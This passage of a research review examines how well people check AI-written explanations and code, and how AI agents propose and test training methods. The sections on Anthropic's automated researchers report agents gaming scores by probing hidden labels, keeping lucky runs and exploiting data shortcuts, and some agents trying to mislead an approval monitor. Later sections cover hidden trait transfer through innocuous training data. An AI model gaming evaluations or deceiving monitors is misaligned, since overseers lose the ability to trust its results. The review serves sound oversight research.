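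The ratings do not show that people missed errors because they felt helped. People rated the explanations after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful. Even so, asking reviewers which explanations they liked would be a poor way for a developer to find out which ones worked. The argument in favour of the answer was the most popular, though the model that wrote it had played no part in producing the answer.

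An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the same gap between liking and performance. They used designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

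### Persuasive explanations of uncertain predictions

In a larger experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*). The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person in census data had earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time.

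Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The researchers predicted before collecting data that more persuasion would lower accuracy, but they found no meaningful change in accuracy with any of the explanations. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. People also took longer to decide after reading them.

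Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. The explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This breakdown was not part of the original plan, so the evidence for it is weaker, but it would explain why accuracy stayed level. In an invented case where the AI is right 70% of the time, suppose an explanation makes people follow 3% more of the right predictions and 7% more of the wrong ones. The gain and the loss cancel out:

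0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0

The table did not contain enough information to determine whether a student had passed. A reader could confirm that the student had missed only two classes, as the explanation stated, and still not know the outcome. An explanation of a proposed training method has the same weakness if each statement in it is true but none shows that the method works.

### When checking becomes cheaper than doing the task

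Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, often without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort, so they don't inevitably trust an answer that comes with an explanation. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, people who guessed the calories in a photo of a meal got a list of ingredients as the explanation, and to check it they would have had to guess the calories in each ingredient.

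The idea can be written as a simplified rule. A reader checks if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. A good explanation lowers c or raises d. A persuasive one can lower the reader's estimate of p, and then the reader checks less.

The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. As in the earlier research, explanations did not reduce overreliance when the mazes were easy. They did reduce it in harder mazes, because solving the maze alone was much more work than checking the explanation. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

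Maze solutions are unusually easy to check, since anyone can trace a route and see whether it reaches the exit. Few claims about a code change are that easy to confirm, but a developer can ask for evidence that is easy to check, such as a short program that reproduces a bug before the change and runs correctly after it. The reviewer can run the program in a minute, and the result does not depend on how well the AI writes.

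The rule also suggests why reviewers may skip checks in ordinary work. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code? (2026)*, a plan for a study, cites earlier evidence that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

### Explanations trained on readers' decisions

If people's ratings are a poor guide, a developer could train the model that writes explanations on what people decide after reading them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, for the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post.

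They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw each post with an explanation from a leading model. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network to predict readers' decisions from the post and the explanation. Let q be the predicted chance that a reader decides correctly. A language model learned to write explanations with the reward

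reward = 1 + ln q, but never less than −5

along with penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. An explanation that gives readers a 90% chance of being right earns 0.89, one that leaves them guessing earns 0.31, and one that misleads 90% of them earns −1.30.

In the final experiment, 693 people judged new posts with explanations from this model or from one of three models trained in other ways. After adjusting for differences between people and posts, the researchers estimated these rates:

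| What the training rewarded | AI posts recognised | Human posts mistaken for AI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted | 60.7% | 33.4% | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by an AI playing the reader, as predicted | 48.2% | 38.2% | 55.1% |
| Correct judgements by the model itself | 48.1% | 39.0% | 54.6% |
| Explanations that an AI judge preferred | 44.3% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

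People did better on both kinds of post with explanations trained on human decisions than with explanations trained in the other ways tested. With explanations trained to score well with an AI judge, they could only guess. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show that explanations trained on human decisions are better than none.

Each explanation is a short list of things to look for in the post, such as informal words or neatly balanced phrases, with no verdict included. Shu and colleagues chose this form so that readers would go back and check the post themselves. But all four models used it, so the form alone cannot account for the better result.

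The explanations may also hint at the answer. A reader who is told to look for spelling mistakes can guess that the writer is human without finding any. In the first round, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the explanation pointed to typical features of AI writing, but only 37.3% when it pointed to typical features of human writing. This suggests that readers often followed the hint, but doesn't prove it, because the posts differed too.

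If they did, the new training may have made the model better at conveying its own answer, which would help readers when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong. One of the comparison models identified the author of a post with 85.7% accuracy, far better than any group of readers. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to report readers' accuracy on posts that the explaining model gets wrong. A reviewer of AI-written changes needs help most in those cases.

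Applying the method to code review would also take more than 3,500 hours, if each judgement took ten minutes and the study collected as many decisions as Shu and colleagues did, and someone would have to know which changes were good.

### What happens when programmers are the judges

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI-written code is harder to review than human code because it looks plausible even when it is faulty. He attributes this to language models producing likely sequences of words. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training can also contribute, by rewarding a model for code that looks right.

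Spinellis also points out that programmers who write code themselves cannot get far without understanding it. But someone reviewing an AI's change that has already passed its automatic tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. People commonly overestimate how well they could explain a mechanism, and Spinellis expects them to do the same with code, with junior programmers most at risk.

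*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experimental test. Its 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. Some researchers hope that people will review short assertions instead of whole programs, much as a reviewer of AI-written proofs reads only the specification.

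The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but caught only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to accept a correct assertion as an incorrect one (73.9 ÷ 51.0). That ratio is no better than that of the best groups of high school graduates judging exam answers, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Spinellis expected experience to improve accuracy, but the study found no evidence that it did.

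Participants did worst on a function that had to return the items two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the faulty assertion gave the result as [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the fault. Participants who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed one took 97.

Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and made people more confident than they were with no comment. This is worrying for AI-written pull requests, because descriptions that leave out significant changes are one of the most common mismatches between description and code.

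These programmers had everything they needed to find the faults, so being able to check a claim is not enough. Comments made people slower without making them more accurate. An exact comment restates the assertion in English, and the reader still has to work out whether the assertion is right. An example such as the two lists above would have been more useful, because a reader can compare one correct result with what the assertion requires. In a smaller think-aloud study, ten developers used examples like this in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, mostly to confirm an existing suspicion.

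In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, labels for human and AI authors had no supported effect, but Rahman and colleagues report that the 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This result supports the demand for small, readable changes more directly than any of the studies of explanations.

### From short questions to changes in AI systems

Engineers who review changes to AI systems have advantages over most of these participants. They know the subject, can take hours instead of minutes, can run the code and can question the author. A bad approval may also have much worse consequences for them than losing a small bonus, and the maze studies suggest that people check more when the stakes are higher.

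Other differences make the engineers' task harder. An assertion about one short function is far simpler than a change whose effect depends on the rest of a codebase. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problems worse. A new training method may also have effects that nobody can see until someone trains a model with it.

Faults are also rarer in real work. About half of the answers were wrong in the exam and assertion studies, whereas a reviewer may see one bad change in fifty. Suppose that accepting a bad change would cost ten hours of repairs and that checking catches half of the bad ones. Under the rule above, a check is worth up to two and a half hours when half of the changes are bad:

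0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 hours

When only 2% are bad, it is worth just six minutes:

0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 hours

A reviewer who thinks this way would run a five-minute test but would not spend an hour reading. If the fault could corrupt a training run, the loss would be much larger than ten hours, and an hour of reading would be worthwhile. But the reviewer would have to know about this risk before deciding how closely to look.

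Researchers still need to test professional reviewers on realistic changes to AI systems, some of them faulty, with and without the AI's rationale. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists as subjects for future studies automation bias in the review of AI-authored changes and which evidence improves such review. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of bad changes accepted, researchers would need nearly 400 independent judgements of bad changes in each group, about four times as many as in the study of exam answers.

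## AI-proposed changes to training: Anthropic's automated researchers

Some changes to training need little explanation because a reviewer can measure the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up training code, which must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's models made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

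A reviewer can time both versions and run the checks without knowing how the AI found the improvement. The checks have to catch false improvements, such as a data loader that saves time by skipping examples. But most changes to training are meant to alter the model that comes out, so the reviewer can't just confirm that everything except the speed stayed the same.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

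*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents invented training methods for weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it recovered:

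score = (accuracy of the method − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the student to 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% scores 0.97. In the project, two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

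Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that on other tasks the agents' best method scored 0.94 for judging mathematics answers and 0.47 for judging code, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not extract a clear enough signal from the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

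### How the agents gamed the score

The agents could not see the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used the scores to work out the labels for the five examples they were least sure about. An agent would change its prediction for one example, leave the rest unchanged, resubmit, and see which version scored higher.

Others trained a method many times with different random numbers, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, the best of 100 runs will on average score about 0.125 too high. Wen and colleagues accept that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although luck on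 the chat data would not explain the 0.94 on mathematics.

The agents also found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge, ran the tests and read off the results. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them.

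The researchers included test problems that differed from the training ones, but methods that took shortcuts by exploiting patterns in the data scored well on those too. The scores were accurate, but they did not measure weak-to-strong supervision, because these methods did not use the weak teacher. Anyone who read the methods could have seen that. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and concludes that people must inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

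### Methods that people can still follow

Wen and colleagues could understand the methods that the agents proposed, and needed far less time to check them than they would have needed to invent them. They nevertheless describe one, called Overlap Density, as alien. It trains the student on only half of the examples, and picks them by four signs:

- whether the teacher's label is predictable from the student's internal representation of the example;
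- whether examples that the student represents similarly have the same label;
- whether there are many such similar examples;
- whether the teacher was moderately unsure, as opposed to very sure or merely guessing.

A specialist can follow each step and still not know why this combination scored 0.75. Even if the diff and the rationale were both clear, the reviewer would have to rely on the experiment.

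The human researchers expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest legibility training as a remedy. Two of these researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment.

### Ten faults and a paper for every method

In a larger project, published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic asked its agents to document each method before they tested it. It had the agents, which were based on Claude Opus 4.8, reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

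For every attempt, an agent submitted a program that trained the model, along with a "mini-paper" that had to give the reasons for the method, at least five related works, the training objective, the origin of the data and the settings. The mini-paper contained no results. The system froze its text before training, so the agent could not later adjust its reasons to fit the results.

Two Claude monitors then checked the submission. One read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The other compared the code with the mini-paper, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. These are the false claims and omissions that Gong and colleagues found most often in AI-written pull requests. Any edit to the code after approval required a new approval.

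Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would have an ordinary average of 41%, but a geometric mean of only 9%:

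√(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap.

### How Anthropic checked the results

Each fault also had a hidden benchmark, which belonged to a separate user account that the agents' software had no permission to read. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. When the agents worked towards only one visible benchmark, their improvement on it did not carry over to the hidden one.

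The researchers also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested. They chose which methods to audit by their hidden-benchmark scores, so the audit is a cleaner test of those methods than the scores are. The trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison, including those with models up to 4.7 times as large.

The check for lost abilities was weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model's likely range of scores on a test of general ability lay entirely below the original's. On a test of following instructions, all ten winning methods lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test's 200 prompts were too few to reliably distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

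Human researchers worked mostly on the measurements. Before accepting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses, checked that the labels were right and confirmed that the benchmark brought out the intended behaviour. The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for a person to rerun, and Claude decided which could go ahead.

After each run, Claude also searched the agents' records, including their private reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases (2.4%). In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. One planned to copy a benchmark's format and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight attempts reached the top three for its fault.

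The true rate could be higher, since the same model did the work and the final check. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and tested more than 50 proposals in about 60 hours. The best proposal used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The score came from the same kind of audit whose results the agent was trying to improve, and covered only the ten faults.

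### What experts found when they read the work

Anthropic's agents always had a measurable score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents questions with no such score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and let agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would review submissions to a leading conference.

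They rejected both papers. One, on controlling a language model's personas, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to, scored 1.

Most of the engineering was sound. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and supplied a script to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results in the final papers. A reviewer who only reran the code would probably have confirmed the numbers.

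The expert reviewers objected to the conclusions drawn from the numbers. In the paper on personas, the agent had picked the personality traits by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular. In the other paper, a few signals from inside the model had failed to reveal a change in the data, and the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing dense and had trouble telling what mattered.

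AI reviewers had noticed many of the same problems, but they listed the fatal ones beside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the new experiments they needed. One outside AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but since both papers were bad, these rejections don't show whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

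A second run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so that others can judge.

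### Readable data with hidden effects

Even an expert who reads every line of a training change may not be able to predict what it will do to a model. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 showed this with a phenomenon they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
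2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. A reviewer could read all the training data and find only numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher in the original experiments also passed on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out those with negative associations. In newer experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, the student picked up a preference for an animal from paraphrases of ordinary sentences unrelated to animals.

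*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that in the original experiments the effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same base model, or from models that behaved alike. One explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the two started from the same weights, the student may also pick up behaviour that the outputs never mention. The same outputs would move an unrelated model's weights in a different direction.

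Later replications found more conditions. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them:

new weights = original weights + (α / r) × B × A

A and B are narrow tables of numbers, α scales the change, and r, the rank, sets how narrow the tables are. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

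The effect was strongest at middle ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Before training, a Qwen model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, the highest rates at any rank were:

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers that named a wolf |
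|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | None | 13.3% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This fragility is also a problem for reviewers, because someone who tested the last model in the table without a system prompt would have little reason to expect the 97.9% result.

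LoRA may not be the only cause. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect was usually absent when they trained all the weights. But they could bring it back with penalties that limit how far training changes the model, and more data made it stronger. The original experiments reliably produced the effect in OpenAI's models, using a training service whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

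A trait can also persist in a model without showing in its behavior. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, researchers passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained on numbers generated by the previous one. Without a system prompt, a tenth-generation model showed no preference for owls. But when the researchers added that model's internal shift to the original model, the preference appeared.

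Checking the examples one by one may miss the signal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that a trait is transmitted by the pattern of which examples survive the filter. Each remaining example would then be harmless, and only the selection as a whole would carry the trait.

These findings bear on Anthropic's August project. The rules against copying stronger models led agents to use the target model's own writing, and 74% of the methods did. In those methods, the teacher and student share a base model by design. The sample mini-paper that Chen and colleagues print uses LoRA with a rank of 16. This doesn't mean the methods passed on anything hidden, but if the model that writes the data has a fault nobody knows about, a reader might not find it in the mini-paper or the data.

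### What a checkable submission might contain

The following submission is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. An AI proposes to train a chat model on 8,000 conversations that the model itself wrote, so that it more often admits when it doesn't know something.

| Item | What the AI submits | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The training program, settings and all 8,000 conversations, with a hash of each file | Confirms that the hashes match the files that will run |
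| Purpose | "Admit ignorance when the answer is unknown, and still answer when it is known" | Decides whether this is desirable |
| Prediction, frozen before training | Admissions on unanswerable questions rise from 40% to at least 60%, and the score for following instructions falls by no more than 2 points | Compares it with the results |
| Reasons | Why the method should work, and what result would show that it doesn't | Looks for steps that do not follow |
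| Origin of the data | The model that wrote the conversations, its full instructions, the filter and the 3,100 conversations that the filter removed | Reads samples of both the kept and the removed conversations |
| Attempts | All 14 versions, including the failures | Compares the list with a log that the AI cannot edit |
| Control | A second model, trained the same way on conversations written without the special instructions | Looks for differences that the purpose doesn't explain |
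| Tests | The tests that the AI has already run | Runs other tests that the AI has not seen |
| Side effects | Behaviour that might get worse | Audits the model under several system prompts, including the one used in training |
| Withdrawal | The previous weights, and the changes that would make the approval out of date, such as a new base model | Confirms that the old version still runs |

Several items resemble Anthropic's mini-papers. The list of attempts is included because agents resubmitted a method until it scored well by luck, which no description of the winning version would reveal. The control follows *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), in which a comparison student trained on data from a model without the special prompt. This control can separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of extra training,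 but it can't expose a fault the model already had, because both sets of conversations would contain it.

Checking the prediction would take about 4,000 prompts for each model, 20 times as many as Anthropic's check used. That many are needed to measure the difference to within two percentage points if both models follow about 70% of the instructions correctly. A reviewer could allow a larger drop, but should then say so in the approval.

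A submission like this would also be long, and the user studies give no reason to expect that more text leads to better decisions. It would be useful mainly for its right-hand column, where the reviewer's work doesn't depend on how well the AI writes.

### Judging by results or keeping people in the research

Chen and colleagues consider their kind of work comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. The programmers described in the previous section missed half of the faulty assertions, so their judgment would be a poor substitute for the benchmark. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main difficulty to move from having ideas to designing good measurements.

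This position is strongest where the measurement captures nearly everything people want, as it does for faster training code. It is weaker where a shortcut can earn the same score, and in the April project the researchers had to look at the methods to know which scores were valid. Someone must also notice faults that no benchmark measures yet. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults among the main dangers of letting AI train AI.

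In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose keeping people in the research itself. Developers would build AI specifically to work with human researchers, and measure how well it does so. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. They expect this to be faster than AI that improves itself alone, and safer, because people could steer the work at every step and would understand more of it.

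They offer no experiments, but the study by Oertel and colleagues partly supports the claim about understanding. People found more faults in code they had written with a model than in code they had never seen. Kirgis and colleagues' work suggests where a collaborator might help. One of their agents planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. A researcher working with it could have objected then, but the reviewers saw only the finished paper.

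The evidence on whether human input speeds up the research is mixed. In April, Anthropic's agents did much better when people gave each one a different, vague starting direction, because otherwise they converged on similar ideas, but they did worse when given a fixed workflow. In August, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Neither project tested continuous collaboration between people and agents, and both used tasks with a clear score, where people probably have least to add.

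Collaboration also takes time that companies hope to save. In the August project, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If a person spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 mini-papers, the reading would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Reading only the ten winners would take five hours. A developer could use scores to shortlist methods and still require that someone understand each one before it goes into a real model, as long as that person can also see how many attempts didn't make the shortlist.
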